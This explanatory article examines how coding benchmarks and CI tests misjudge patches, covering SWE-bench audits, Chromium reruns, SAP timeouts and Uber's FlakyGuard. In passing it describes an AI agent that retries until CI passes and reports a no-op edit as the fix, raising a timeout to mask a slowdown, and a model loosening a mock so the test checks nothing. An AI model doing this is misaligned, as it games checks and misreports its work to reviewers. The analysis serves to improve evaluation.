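Both main flaws cause tests to reject correct fixes. The audit was unlikely to find many tests that accept wrong fixes, because it examined only tasks that a model often failed. Tasks with lax tests are easy to pass, so they would tend not to enter the sample.

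For the same reason, 59.4% is not the error rate of the whole benchmark. The audit examined 138 of the 500 tasks and found flaws in 82, or 16.4% of the benchmark. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* reported that at least 59.4% of the benchmark's tasks are flawed, more than three times the share the audit found. Even 16.4% is well above the 5–10% Brand and Denain estimated in 2025. They inspected 40 of the 85 tasks that none of the five top-ranked systems could solve, and extrapolated from the 14 they judged invalid.

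Unfair tests also favor models that remember the answer. In django-14725, the tests require a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't explicitly ask for, so an equally good fix without it would fail. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, while working on the task, recalled that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. The task was one of 31 that GPT-5.2 solved although OpenAI had judged them almost impossible.

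### The same problems in SWE-bench Pro

When OpenAI gave up on SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks. Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* reports that, to try to avoid these problems, human experts wrote a problem statement and a list of requirements for each task and checked the tests for relevance and flakiness. Within eight months, the best models' pass rate on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%.

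OpenAI then audited that benchmark too, in July 2026. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an automated filter that examined the instructions, tests and model attempts for each of the 731 public tasks, and flagged 286 as possibly broken. AI agents investigated each flagged task in its own code repository, with a researcher making the final decision, and judged 200 broken (27.4% of the public tasks). A separate review, in which five software engineers examined each flagged task, found 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken, and it withdrew its recommendation.

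This percentage, unlike the 59.4%, is a share of all the public tasks. It could still be too low, because neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed. OpenAI sorts the defects into four kinds, which affect the result differently:

| Defect | What happens to a patch | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | A correct patch fails because its implementation differs | False rejection |
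| Underspecified prompt | A patch that does all the prompt asks fails on an unstated requirement | False rejection |
| Misleading prompt | A patch that follows the prompt fails the tests | False rejection |
| Low-coverage tests | An incomplete patch passes | False acceptance |

In February, OpenAI had called the second defect "wide tests", which implied that the tests were at fault, whereas the new name implies that the prompt is. Either description fits, since the tests check a requirement that the prompt doesn't state. A benchmark's maintainers can fix this by adding the requirement to the prompt or removing it from the tests.

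An independent audit of the entire benchmark gives some support to OpenAI's figure. *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, a LessWrong post, estimates that 15–24% of the tasks are unsolvable because of ambiguity or overly narrow tests, some of which require the developers' exact class names. That range doesn't include lax tests. Excluding the tasks that OpenAI flagged mainly for low test coverage reduces its totals to about 23% in the agents' review and 25% in the engineers', close to the top of the range.

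The two OpenAI reviews disagreed most about lax tests, the only one of the four defects that lets a wrong fix through. The engineers chose low coverage as the most common issue for 9.4% of the benchmark (about 69 tasks), compared with 4.1% (about 30) in the agents' review. An overly strict test usually produces a failed run and an error message, as with pylint's missing function name, but when a test is too lax the run passes, and the reviewer has to work out which check is missing.

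## Chromium: how flaky tests and reruns hide regressions

The patches in the last section passed because no test caught the fault. A test can also catch a fault and have its result thrown away. Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, has about 200,000 tests, and its CI system, LuCI, reruns the ones that fail. Haben, Habchi and colleagues (2023), in *The Importance of Discerning Flaky from Fault-triggering Test Failures*, describe the rule:

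- If a test passes on its first run, it counts as passed.
- If it fails, LuCI reruns it up to five times. If a rerun passes, LuCI labels the test flaky and lets the build through.
- If all six runs fail, the build fails.

One of Chromium's tests checks that printing a very large canvas doesn't crash the browser. In one build it timed out after 31 seconds, then passed in 15 seconds when rerun, so LuCI labelled it flaky. The developers explained that the test uses a huge amount of memory, which sometimes makes the browser's graphics process run out of memory and crash. The crash was real, although the test's extreme memory use may have provoked it.

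### Why large projects rerun failures

If each of 200,000 tests fails for a harmless reason once in 10,000 runs, an average build has 20 false alarms, and the chance of a build with none is about two in a billion.

Haben and colleagues looked at 10,000 Chromium builds. Every build had at least one test that failed and then passed, and the average was 178 such tests per build. If Chromium had required every test to pass the first time, all 10,000 builds would have failed, and a project that merges only passing builds would have merged none of them. With reruns, 7,585 of the builds passed.

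Google's other software has the same problem. *A Survey on How Test Flakiness Affects Developers* (Gruber and Fraser, 2022) cites Google figures in which 1.5% of all test executions give a flaky result and 84% of changes from pass to fail involve a flaky test. A Google developer whose test starts failing therefore has good reason to rerun it before looking for a bug.

### The chance of blocking a real fault

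The same rule can let through real faults that show up only some of the time. Suppose a fault in a patch makes a test fail with probability *p* on each run, and the runs are independent. LuCI blocks the build only if the test fails six times in a row, which has probability *p*⁶. The test passes the first time with probability 1 − *p*, and LuCI labels it flaky with the remaining probability, *p* − *p*⁶.

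| Failure rate per run (*p*) | Passes first time | Labelled flaky | Blocks the build |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 10% | 0.0001% |
| 50% | 50% | 48.4% | 1.6% |
| 90% | 10% | 36.9% | 53.1% |
| 99% | 1% | 4.9% | 94.1% |

Without reruns, the chance of blocking the build would be *p*, or 50% in the second row instead of 1.6%. With reruns, a fault has to make the test fail in about 89% of runs before LuCI is more likely to block it than to let it through.

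A fault that gets through stays in the shared code, where later builds test it again. At *p* = 0.5, the chance that at least one build has failed reaches 50% after about 44 builds. By then, LuCI will have labelled the test flaky about 21 times, and a developer who checks the test's history will probably conclude that the failure is another flake.

An AI agent that keeps pushing changes until CI passes gets a new set of test runs with each push. At *p* = 0.9, a blocked patch has a 47% chance of passing the next build even if the agent's new edit does nothing, and an 85% chance of passing at least one of the next three. The agent may then report the useless edit as the fix.

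### What a run of passes establishes

The converse question is how much a series of passes says about the failure rate. A test that fails with probability *p* passes *n* independent runs in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which this probability drops to 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For large *n* this is roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, but small *n* requires the exact formula. Three passes give a bound of 63%, so the fault could still appear in more than half of runs. Twenty passes, the number Wang and colleagues used to filter out flaky tests, lower the bound to 14%, and a thousand passes lower it to 0.3%.

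Some engineers do run tests that often. For *A Qualitative Study on the Sources, Impacts, and Mitigation Strategies*, Habchi, Haben and colleagues (2021) interviewed 14 practitioners. One of them, an engineering manager at a music company, wants a new test to pass a thousand times, across different configurations and devices, before anyone adds it to the suite. The bound then applies to the average failure rate across all those runs, so a test that always fails on one device could still get through if very few of the runs used that device.

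The bound never reaches zero, however many times the test passes. *Do Test and Environmental Complexity Increase Flakiness?* (2024) therefore treats flakiness as a rate, the share of a test's executions that fail on code where it has also passed. In earlier work on SAP HANA, a commercial database, the same researchers found that most of the system tests run before a merge would show some flakiness if repeated often enough.

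### When runs are not independent

Both formulas assume that runs are independent, but real runs often are not. *Systemic Flakiness* (2025) reports that flaky tests often fail together in the same test suite runs, from the same root cause. If a network connection drops for ten minutes, all six runs may fall within the outage. Six failures then provide little more evidence than one, and LuCI blocks sound code.

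A rerun can also remove the condition that caused the failure. Suppose a patch breaks the program only when its cache, a store of recent results, is empty. The first run fails but fills the cache, so the second run passes. LuCI therefore never blocks the patch, even though it causes a failure in every build.

In Chromium's data, 9.5% of the flaky tests had also flaked in each of the 35 preceding builds. If runs were independent, a test that fails a single run with probability *p* would fail and then pass within one build with probability *p* − *p*⁶, which is at most about 58%. The chance of 35 such builds in a row would then be below one in a hundred million, so something about the rerun itself must help these tests pass.

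In other projects, flaky tests often kept failing when rerun. *230,439 Test Failures Later* (Alshammari, Ammann and colleagues, 2024) cites a study by Lam and colleagues in which roughly half of the flaky tests failed every time they were rerun separately from the rest of the suite. It also cites work by Bell and colleagues in which the rerun feature of Maven, a build tool for Java, confirmed only 23% of flaky failures as flaky.

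The evidence is mixed on whether overloaded machines are a shared cause of flaky failures. Leinen, Perathoner and Pretschner (2024), in *On the Impact of Hitting System Resource Limits on Test Flakiness*, measured processor use during 232 user-interface tests from macOS projects. The 23 flaky tests spent more time at the processor's limit than the stable ones did, but they spent less time there when they failed than when they passed.

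### Flaky tests that reveal faults

Haben and colleagues used test results from 10,000 consecutive builds on one of Chromium's Linux test systems, from March to December 2022, to check whether flaky tests only raise false alarms. If so, a team could switch them off and lose nothing. The researchers call a test fault-revealing if it failed all six runs in at least one build.

Across 10,000 Chromium builds, the study found 23,374 flaky tests and 2,343 fault-revealing ones. The two groups shared 897 tests, so 38.3% of the tests that revealed a fault had also flaked in another build. Of the 2,415 builds that failed, 1,766 (73%) had faults revealed only by tests that had been flaky in other builds. If Chromium had ignored every test with a record of flakiness, those 1,766 builds would have passed.

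In interviews by Habchi and colleagues, four practitioners said they quarantine flaky tests, which means moving them where they can't block a build, and four said they delete them.

The study's definition of a real fault leads to errors in both directions. A harmless flaky test can fail six times by chance. If a project had just 20 harmless tests that each failed half the time, independently, at least one would fail all six runs in 27% of builds, which is more than the 24% of Chromium's builds that failed at all. Some of the 1,766 builds may therefore have contained no fault. Haben and colleagues acknowledge that some fault-revealing tests may be flaky, and they use LuCI's labels because Chromium's developers work from them too.

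The opposite error, counting a real fault as flaky, matters more for reruns. If a fault makes a test fail half the time, the test will almost never fail six runs in a row, so the study counts the failure as flaky. Any such failures are included in the 1.83 million flaky failures, and the study gives no estimate of how many regressions LuCI's reruns let through. The *p*⁶ formula gives a probability only for a fault whose failure rate is already known.

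### Precise predictions that miss most faults

Reruns also take a lot of computing time. *How Far Are We from Detecting Flaky Tests?* (Gültekin, Berndt and colleagues, 2026) cites a report from SAP that handling flaky failures with reruns takes 500 hours of computing a day on the main branch of HANA alone. Researchers have therefore trained models to predict which tests are flaky without rerunning them.

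Haben and colleagues tried a popular method on Chromium. Their model learned from the words in each test's source code, using the first 8,000 builds, and they evaluated it on the failures in the last 2,000:

| | Model labels it flaky | Model labels it not flaky |
|---|---|---|
| Flaky failures (217,503) | 215,068 | 2,435 |
| Fault-triggering failures (2,320) | 1,768 | 552 |

The model's precision, the share of its "flaky" labels that are correct, is 99.2% (215,068 of 216,836). But it also labelled 76.2% of the fault-triggering failures as flaky (1,768 of 2,320). These mistakes barely lower precision because flaky failures outnumber fault-triggering ones by 94 to 1. A model that labelled every failure flaky would miss every fault and still reach 98.9% precision.

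Of the 1,768 failures, 463 came from tests that had flaked during the training period. Calling these tests flaky is correct, but these failures still indicated faults. Even a perfect detector of flaky tests would hide those 463, or 20% of all fault-triggering failures. The other 1,305 came from tests with no such history, so the model was wrong about them.

The 76.2% is the share of fault-revealing failures that Chromium would have missed by trusting the predictor instead of LuCI's reruns. The reruns caught all 2,320 of these failures, because a failure was put in this category only if the test failed every rerun. The figure also counts failures rather than faults, and a single fault can make many tests fail. One build had 579 fault-revealing tests.

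Haben and colleagues caused some of the confusion in 2023 by describing the 76.2% as a share of "all regression faults". The published version, *The Importance of Accounting for Execution Failures when Predicting Test Flakiness* (2024), correctly describes it as a share of the test executions that reveal faults. The study found that Chromium would have missed about a third of fault-triggering failures by ignoring all failures of flaky tests, but Alshammari and colleagues describe the 76% as the share of faults missed under that policy.

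Haben and colleagues then trained the model on individual failures instead of tests. This reduced the share of fault-triggering failures labelled flaky to 20.3%, but the model also labelled 8.7% of flaky failures as fault-triggering. That produced about 19,000 false alarms in 2,000 builds, up from 2,435. When they added each test's running time and recent flakiness as inputs, false alarms fell to about 2,800, but the share of fault-triggering failures labelled flaky rose to 42.3%. They considered neither version good enough to use in Chromium's CI.

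### Real bugs dismissed as flakes

Developers also describe dismissing real failures. In the interviews by Habchi and colleagues, the manager at the music company said people ignore a result because "it is just a flake, except it is an actual problem in a product". He also described publishing code that "breaks one out of three times". Under LuCI's rule, a fault with that failure rate would block about one build in 729.

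Another interviewee, a researcher with 35 years' experience, gave memory problems as an example of flaky tests. She said her team detected them when they appeared at the customer's site. After a customer complained, she reran the relevant test many times and reproduced the bug. The test had failed because of a real bug, and Habchi and colleagues point out that treating it as flaky was a mistake.

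People may rerun failures more readily than passes. Gruber and Fraser asked 335 developers and testers how often they saw various effects of flakiness, on a scale from 0 (never) to 4 (always). Among the 102 who worked at the car maker BMW, rerunning a failure without analysing it averaged 2.54, and rerunning a pass on suspicion of a hidden bug averaged 1.54. Rerunning only failures favours bad patches, because it can turn a failure into a pass but never the reverse. The averages were close among the other 233 respondents (1.89 for failures and 2.00 for passes), far fewer of whom used CI.

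The pressure to rerun tests is understandable, since 76% of respondents at BMW said that flaky tests hinder them in merging pull requests very often or always. *Surveying the Developer Experience of Flaky Tests* (Parry, Kapfhammer and colleagues, 2022) found that developers who encounter flaky tests more often may be more likely to ignore potentially genuine failures.

All of this is self-reported, but Gruber and Fraser also cite a study by Rahman and Rigby, which found that Firefox builds with failing flaky tests receive more crash reports from users than the average build. The ignored failures may not have caused the crashes, because unstable code could produce both the test failures and the crashes.

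### Judging flakiness from the test code

Language models performed poorly in one study at recognising flaky tests from their code, even though they can follow what the code does better than a word-based predictor can. Berndt, Kessel and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Classify Flaky Tests Using Only Test Code?*, gave three models (GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-120b and Qwen3-Coder-480b) the code of individual tests and asked whether each was flaky. The best score was 0.27 on a correlation measure where 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Repeating the same prompt changed up to a quarter of the answers.

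Flaky tests are hard to recognise partly because the cause is often outside the test. Two reviewers examined 50 flaky tests and rated how likely a proficient Java developer would be to recognise each one. Some were easy, such as a test that compared JSON text as if its fields always came in the same order. Others were nearly impossible, such as a test that depended on a counter that other code increased, with no sign of this in the test itself.

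Earlier detectors had far higher reported F1 scores, up to 0.98 (F1 combines precision and recall). Gültekin and colleagues found that much of this success came from flaws in the data and the evaluation. In one widely used dataset, the "non-flaky" examples were repaired versions of the flaky tests, so a model could learn to recognise the repair. Berndt and colleagues describe a project where checking for a single added line, `Enums.iterations=0;`, gives an F1 score of 0.96.

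To remove this shortcut, Gültekin and colleagues reused developer-confirmed flaky tests from that dataset and found new non-flaky ones by running tests from 57 projects 500 times each. They trained two detectors on some projects and tested them on others. The F1 scores for flaky tests were 0.035 and 0.070, while labelling every test flaky would have scored 0.054. When they allowed tests from the same project in both training and evaluation, the scores on the same data rose to 0.746 and 0.686.

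The detectors did identify 261 of 263 flaky tests in another collection, which consists mostly of kinds of flakiness whose cause tends to be visible in the code. Test code alone is therefore enough to detect some kinds of flakiness. These detectors used CodeBERT, a small and fairly old model. Neither 2026 study tested an agent that can read the rest of the project and run the test. Berndt and colleagues report that supplying the relevant surrounding code helped in preliminary experiments.

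Gültekin and colleagues argue that researchers should ask whether a particular failure is flaky, or how likely a test is to fail in a given environment. They collected 86 whole-application tests that had both passed and failed on the same version of the code. The test code and CI log together revealed a cause for only 42% of them, and the rest needed further evidence from running the software.

Alshammari and colleagues tried a simpler way to judge individual failures by comparing the error trace of a new failure with the traces of earlier ones. They used 498 flaky tests from 22 Java projects and planted faults in the code to produce genuine failures. In some projects the comparison never mistook a genuine failure for a flaky one, but in others it was useless. It can't help when both kinds of failure leave the same trace. This may happen when a test times out once because the machine is slow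 and again because a patch has made the program wait forever.

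## SAP HANA: what raising a timeout fixes and what it hides

Raising the limit after a timeout often makes the run pass. That is the right fix if the machine was slow, but it hides the fault if the patched code is slow.

### Three kinds of timeout

The effect of a longer limit depends on what the limit applies to.

| Limit | Effect of raising it on the product | Effect on what tests can detect |
|---|---|---|
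| In the product: how long a caller waits for a reply | Users wait longer before they see an error or the program retries | Faults that appear only after a timeout become rarer in tests |
| In a test: how long it waits for a condition, such as a page appearing | None | A slower product passes |
| On a whole test or CI job | None | CI takes longer to stop a blocked test, and a general slowdown can pass |

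In the double-charge example, `pay` waits up to five seconds for the gateway, and that limit is part of the product. Raising it to ten would prevent the second charge when the reply takes six seconds, but not when it takes eleven. With three attempts, customers could also wait 30 seconds for an error message instead of 15. A reviewer should treat such an edit as a change in behaviour, even if it was made to stop a test from failing.

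Limits in tests and CI jobs never reach customers, so raising them looks harmless.

### Tenfold limits at SAP

In *Taming Timeout Flakiness*, Berndt, Baltes and Bach (2024) studied time limits on whole tests in SAP HANA. SAP requires a time limit for every test so that a blocked test doesn't occupy a machine indefinitely. A "test" here is a batch that may contain thousands of separate tests, and the study covered about 800 batches that run before a merge. SAP's rerun rule is much like Chromium's, but with three reruns.

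The researchers used idle servers at weekends to run the tests at least 100 times on the same version of the code. On other versions, they did the same with every limit multiplied by ten. All the versions had already passed SAP's full set of pre-merge tests, so the researchers could treat nearly all failures as false alarms. Each row below is a different version:

| Limits | Runs of each test | Share of tests that were flaky |
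|---|---|---|
| Normal | 100 | 49% |
| Ten times longer | 100 | 17% |
| Normal | 160 | 70% |
| Ten times longer | 150 | 43% |

The study's main result is the drop from 49% to 17%, a reduction of 65%. The reduction is smaller in the two longer series, about 39%, perhaps because more runs expose rarer failures unrelated to time limits. The code also changed between versions, so the longer limits may not explain all of either reduction.

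Timeouts also fell from about 70% of flaky failures under normal limits to 10% under the longer ones. In about half of the remaining timeouts, the test ran for more than twice its configured limit because the machine was too unresponsive to stop it. This happened to several tests at once on the same machine, and Berndt and colleagues attribute it to broken hardware. A longer limit won't fix broken hardware or a permanently blocked test.

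### Choosing a limit by its cost

SAP's developers had mostly chosen limits by hand. Of 1,152 current tests, 251 had a limit that someone had changed since the test was created, in some cases up to ten times. Berndt and colleagues propose calculating the limit instead, by minimising the average machine time per test:

cost = *T* + *m*(1 − *P*)*T* + *h*·*t*·(*m* + 1)

Here *t* is the limit, *T* is the average running time under that limit, *P* is the probability that the test finishes in time, and *m* is the number of reruns, which is three at SAP. The last term covers tests that hang, for example in an endless loop. A test hangs with probability *h*, and it then uses the whole limit in the first run and in every rerun.

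The researchers estimate *P* from the mean and spread of earlier running times, using a version of Cantelli's inequality, which limits how often a value can fall far above its average. This avoids having to rerun the tests at many different limits. They work through one test as an example, without the term for hangs:

| Limit | Finishes in time | Average run | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes (the developers' choice) | 85% | 1.55 min | 2.25 min |
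| 6 minutes | 96% | 1.77 min | 1.98 min |
| 31 minutes | 100% | 2.12 min | 2.12 min |

By the formula, six minutes is the best limit, even though it leaves some false alarms. Including hangs would favour shorter limits, but three minutes would be better than six only if the test hung in more than about 2% of runs. The researchers found the probability of a hang hard to determine, so they left it out and capped each limit at twice the longest recorded running time.

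Across all the tests, the calculated limits removed 80% of flaky timeouts and lowered the median limit from 15 minutes to 11. A two-hour limit for every test removed 99.5%. It also reduced the average cost by a factor of 20, while the calculated limits reduced it by a factor of 10 at best, but this comparison again left out hangs. SAP adopted the two-hour limit, partly because it was easier to explain to developers. A test that hangs in all four runs now uses eight hours of machine time, compared with one hour under the old median limit.

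The formula doesn't account for real slowdowns that the longer limit lets through. The experiment couldn't measure them either, because the researchers had chosen versions they believed to be free of major defects. The study therefore gives good evidence that longer limits reduce false rejection at SAP, but none about false acceptance.

In the worked example, the 31-minute limit is nearly 15 times the average running time of 2.12 minutes, so a patch that made the test ten times slower would usually pass. But with a three-minute limit, 15% of runs fail although nothing is wrong. In another of the study's examples, a test's average running time grew steadily until it approached the limit and the test became flaky. Developers raised the limit and the flakiness disappeared. The test may have gained new cases, or the database may have become slower, and the longer limit would remove the failures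 either way.

Developers at Mozilla also had trouble choosing limits. In *Understanding Flaky Tests* (Eck, Palomba and colleagues, 2019), 21 of them classified 200 flaky tests they had fixed. Of these, 18 were timeouts of individual tests, with a median effort of 4 on a scale from 1 to 5. The developers had raised the limit in 85% of these cases, but said that finding the right value was unexpectedly hard. Tests grow without anyone adjusting the limit, and a failed download can use up the time. The developers attributed all 18 cases to the test code, but they were classifying their own fixes, so the study would probably miss cases where they had mistaken a slow product for a slow test.

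### A lock that makes customers wait

The following case is invented. A shop's program sometimes loses an order from a customer's running total when several orders arrive at once. Two threads, parts of the program that run at the same time, both read the old total, and the second to finish overwrites the first one's result. An AI agent adds a lock, which lets only one thread at a time run the code inside it. The project already has a test for simultaneous orders:

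```python
def add_order(customer, order):
    with lock:                           # the fix: one thread at a time
        customer.total += order.amount
        send_receipt(customer, order)    # takes 0.5 s, needs no lock

def test_sixteen_orders_at_once():
    customer = Customer(total=0)
    with ThreadPoolExecutor(16) as pool:
        jobs = [pool.submit(add_order, customer, Order(10))
                for _ in range(16)]
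        done, late = wait(jobs, timeout=5)
    assert not late                      # all finished within 5 s
    assert customer.total == 160
```

Before the patch, the program sent all 16 receipts at the same time, which took about 0.5 seconds. Now each order holds the lock while its receipt goes out, so the last order finishes after 16 × 0.5 = 8 seconds. Several orders are still waiting after five seconds, so the first assertion fails.

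If the agent raises the limit to 30 seconds, the test passes. The total is 160 and the program sends every receipt, so assertions about those results pass too. But the product is 16 times slower under this load, and with 100 simultaneous orders the last customer would wait 50 seconds. The correct fix is to move `send_receipt` out of the locked block, which keeps the total right and brings the time back to about 0.5 seconds.

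Reruns at the original limit would not hide this fault, because the test fails every time.

### The same failure on an overloaded machine

Now suppose the agent's patch is sound and releases the lock before sending the receipt, but the CI machine is so busy with other builds that each receipt takes eight seconds. The same assertion fails. Customers aren't affected because the shop's own servers aren't overloaded, so raising the limit to 30 seconds is the right fix.

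A few clean runs at the new limit can't distinguish this from the lock defect, because the test would pass either way. The bound from the Chromium section applies only to how often the test exceeds 30 seconds, not to why it needed more than five.

Timing the operation in other conditions does separate the two explanations:

| | New code, 1 order | New code, 16 orders | Old code, 16 orders |
|---|---|---|---|
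| Lock defect, idle machine | 0.5 s | 8 s | 0.5 s |
| Sound patch, overloaded machine | 8 s | 8 s | 8 s |

With the lock defect, the time grows with the number of orders, and the old code is still fast. On the overloaded machine, even a single order is slow, and so is the old code. The comparison is fair only if both versions run under the same load. Real timings vary more than these, so a developer would alternate between the versions several times. This takes a few minutes of machine time, which is little compared with the harm of releasing the lock defect.

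### Waiting for an event instead of the clock

Many timing failures come from tests that pause for a fixed time and then check the result. If the pause is too short for a busy machine, the test fails, and if it is longer than necessary, every run wastes time. A test can instead wait for an event, such as a button becoming clickable, and continue as soon as it happens. It still needs a time limit in case the event never happens, but raising that limit doesn't slow down runs that pass.

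*An Empirical Analysis of UI-based Flaky Tests* (Romano, Song and colleagues, 2021) examined 235 flaky tests of web and Android user interfaces. About 45% were flaky because they did not wait properly for something, such as data from a server or the end of an animation. Across all 235 tests, developers added or lengthened a delay in 21 cases, repaired the waiting mechanism in 43, and removed or disabled the test in 73.

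One of the lengthened delays was in Next.js, a framework for building websites. The test breaks a page's source file, pauses, and checks that the browser shows the expected error message. The developers raised the pause from 3 seconds to 10 because a busy CI machine could need longer than 3. Romano and colleagues note that the longer pause makes the failure less likely but doesn't fix its root cause. A test that waited for the message would finish as soon as it appeared.

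Some of the repaired mechanisms are not event waits. In a test for Gestalt, Pinterest's collection of interface components, a call was meant to pause the test for 200 milliseconds, but the developers had left out the keyword `await`, so the test continued without pausing. They fixed the pause by adding the keyword, but its length is still fixed.

Waiting for the wrong event can also make a test flaky. A test for JHipster, a tool that generates web applications, waited until a button was displayed and then clicked it. The button could be visible while another element still covered it, so the click sometimes failed. The test needed to wait until the button was clickable.

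Developers often choose a longer wait anyway. *Time-based Repair for Asynchronous Wait Flaky Tests in Web Testing* (2023) cites a study of six Microsoft projects in which developers preferred to simply increase the wait time. But according to Eck and colleagues, Mozilla's developers fixed 86% of 52 cases of improper waiting by adding a wait for the event the test needed.

Event waits reduce false alarms, but a generous limit on one still accepts a slow product. The shop's test already uses an event wait, since it continues as soon as all 16 orders finish, and at 30 seconds it misses the lock defect. It is possible to choose an event that the defect prevents altogether. In the test below, a barrier holds each thread until all 16 have arrived:

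```python
def test_receipts_do_not_queue(monkeypatch):
    everyone = Barrier(16)
    monkeypatch.setattr(shop, "send_receipt",
        lambda customer, order: everyone.wait(timeout=30))
    customer = Customer(total=0)
    with ThreadPoolExecutor(16) as pool:
        jobs = [pool.submit(shop.add_order, customer, Order(10))
                for _ in range(16)]
    for job in jobs:
        job.result()                     # raises if the barrier timed out
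```

The test replaces `send_receipt` with a stand-in that waits at the barrier. If the code holds the lock while sending receipts, the first thread waits at the barrier with the lock and the other 15 can never get there, so the test fails however high the time limit is. With the sound patch, the test passes if all 16 threads reach the barrier within 30 seconds, even on a slow machine. This checks directly that orders don't block each other, without relying on how long a receipt takes.

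### Two timing changes in public projects

AI agents may be no worse than people at writing tests that wait properly. *Beyond Test Presence* (2026), which compares tests by agents and people in open-source projects, found code patterns associated with asynchronous waiting in 1.4% of the agents' tests and 1.9% of the people's. These patterns aren't observed failures, and they don't show how well either group diagnoses a timeout.

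A 2026 change to the tests of MongoDB, a database, shows how difficult that diagnosis can be. In *increase test timeout in network_interface_integration_test*, Goffredo attributes a failure to a very rare race condition, a fault that depends on the order of events. He believes Linux suspended the program running the test for many milliseconds and that the database was not at fault. He considered adding another synchronisation point but wasn't confident it would prevent the race, so he raised the timeouts. He attached a transcript of a conversation with an AI about the failure, so the change was at least AI-assisted, though it is unclear from the ticket who or what wrote it.

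Goffredo found that he could reproduce the failure by adding a sleep between the creation of a request and its sending. This shows that a delay at this point is enough to make the test fail, but not what caused the delay in CI. The cause could have been a suspended test program or a fault in the networking code that held the request back. He acknowledges that the failure didn't necessarily happen this way, but thinks it probably did. Timestamps from the failed run could strengthen his explanation if they showed the whole test program stopping at once. Nothing in the ticket shows that the longer limits were wrong, but the failure is so rare that it would take a very large number of clean runs to show that they had helped.

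A November 2025 review in OpenJDK, the open-source version of Java, contains more direct evidence, though nobody presented the change as AI-written. In the *RFR* ("request for review"), a developer proposed raising one test's time limit from 120 to 240 seconds. He wrote that the test and the code both looked fine, and that the test probably failed when the machine was under load, since it deliberately fills the network buffers.

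The reviewer had no objection to a longer limit but doubted that it would help. OpenJDK's test runner multiplies each limit by a set factor, which was now back at 4, so the test would already have eight minutes. Doubling the limit would probably just make it fail after sixteen. In the process capture, a record of what the program was doing when the test timed out, the code writing data and the code reading it both appeared to be stuck, and he suspected a race condition. He added that he hadn't studied the test in depth, so his suspicion still needed investigating. Two captures taken a minute apart could help show whether the code was stuck, because more data should have got through by the second if the machine were merely slow.

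## Uber's FlakyGuard: test repairs that pass every rerun and are still refused

An AI system that repairs flaky tests, which fail at random, can change anything in them, from the time limit to what they check. *FlakyGuard* (Li, Behrang and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system at Uber, the ride-hailing company. Over six months, the system produced 380 repairs that passed every rerun, and Uber's developers accepted 197 of them.

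### How FlakyGuard repairs a test

FlakyGuard works on Uber's shared code in the programming language Go, which has more than 100 million lines. For each test that Uber's ticketing system reports as flaky, it goes through these steps:

1. It runs the test 1,000 times to get a failure, with a setting that varies the timing of concurrent tasks. If the test never fails, other tests may be interfering with it, so FlakyGuard runs the whole group 1,000 times. It stops if that produces no failure either.
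2. It adds logging to the code and records which functions call which during the failing runs.
3. A language model follows these calls down from the test. At each function, it chooses which of the next ones look relevant to the failure, and at the end it narrows its choice to at most five.
4. The model names a likely cause, explains it and proposes a change. Its instructions allow it to change test code but not product code.
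5. FlakyGuard builds the changed test and runs it as many times as in the first step. Any failure or timeout rules the change out, and the model tries again, up to 18 times within two hours.
6. If every run passes, the change goes to the developers for review.

The third step is needed because a medium-sized service at Uber has over 100,000 lines of code, far more than the model can usefully read at once. In the paper's main example, the failing runs used 264 functions, and the model narrowed them down to five.

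Li and colleagues used OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both now several generations old. On the same 295 flaky tests, o1 produced passing repairs for 194 and Claude for 173. Each model repaired some tests that the other couldn't.

In regular use, FlakyGuard attempted 1,115 tests:

| | Tests | Share of the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Flaky tests attempted | 1,115 | – |
| Failure reproduced | 798 | 71.6% |
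| Repair passed every rerun | 380 | 47.6% |
| Developers accepted the repair | 197 | 51.8% |

Developers therefore accepted a repair for about 18% of the flaky tests that FlakyGuard attempted.

The reruns can still miss rare failures. A test that fails on average once in 1,000 independent runs has a 37% chance of passing all 1,000 after an edit that has no effect.

### A mock that stops requiring the call

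More reruns would show that an edit didn't fix the flakiness, but they can't expose a repair that removes the check. In the paper's main example, a test calls `AddProgram`. Several calls further down, the product code starts `UpdateInfo` in the background and doesn't wait for it. The test replaces the database with a mock and expects a call to `UpdateInfo`. On a busy CI machine, the test can end before the background task makes that call, and the mock then reports it as missing.

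Slightly simplified, the product code and the three versions of the test look like this:

```go
// product code, several calls below AddProgram
data, err := db.GetInfo(ctx, email)
go db.UpdateInfo(ctx, data)           // "go" starts it in the background

// original test: expects a call to UpdateInfo
mock.UpdateInfo().Return(nil)
err := AddProgram(ctx, request)

// relaxed test: at most one call
mock.UpdateInfo().Return(nil).MaxTimes(1)
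err := AddProgram(ctx, request)

// FlakyGuard's repair: wait for the call
var wg sync.WaitGroup
wg.Add(1)                             // one call to wait for
mock.UpdateInfo().Run(func(...) { wg.Done() }).Return(nil)
err := AddProgram(ctx, request)
wg.Wait()                             // continue once it has happened
```

When Li and colleagues gave the model only the test code, it first removed the mock, which failed validation. It then produced the relaxed version, which requires "at most one call" and so also allows none. According to the documentation for gomock, a mock library that appears in another of the paper's examples, setting a maximum number of calls normally lowers the minimum to zero.

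With the product code in view, the model could find the real cause and make the test wait. The three versions behave as follows:

| | Call arrives in time | Call arrives late | No call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original test | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| At most one call | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Wait for the call | Passes | Passes | Fails at the time limit |

The product code makes the call, so every rerun falls under "in time" or "late". Both repairs pass in either case, so no number of reruns can show which is better. They differ only when the call is missing, which never happens while the product code stays the same.

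A developer can tell the two repairs apart in one run by deleting the line that launches `UpdateInfo`, a manual form of mutation testing. The relaxed test still passes even though the product no longer updates anything, while the waiting test fails. Adding a delay before the call makes the original test fail reliably and shows whether a repair fixes the timing problem.

If the call is missing, the waiting test hangs until its time limit, and a developer could mistake the result for another flaky timeout. A shorter wait that fails with a message naming `UpdateInfo` would be clearer.

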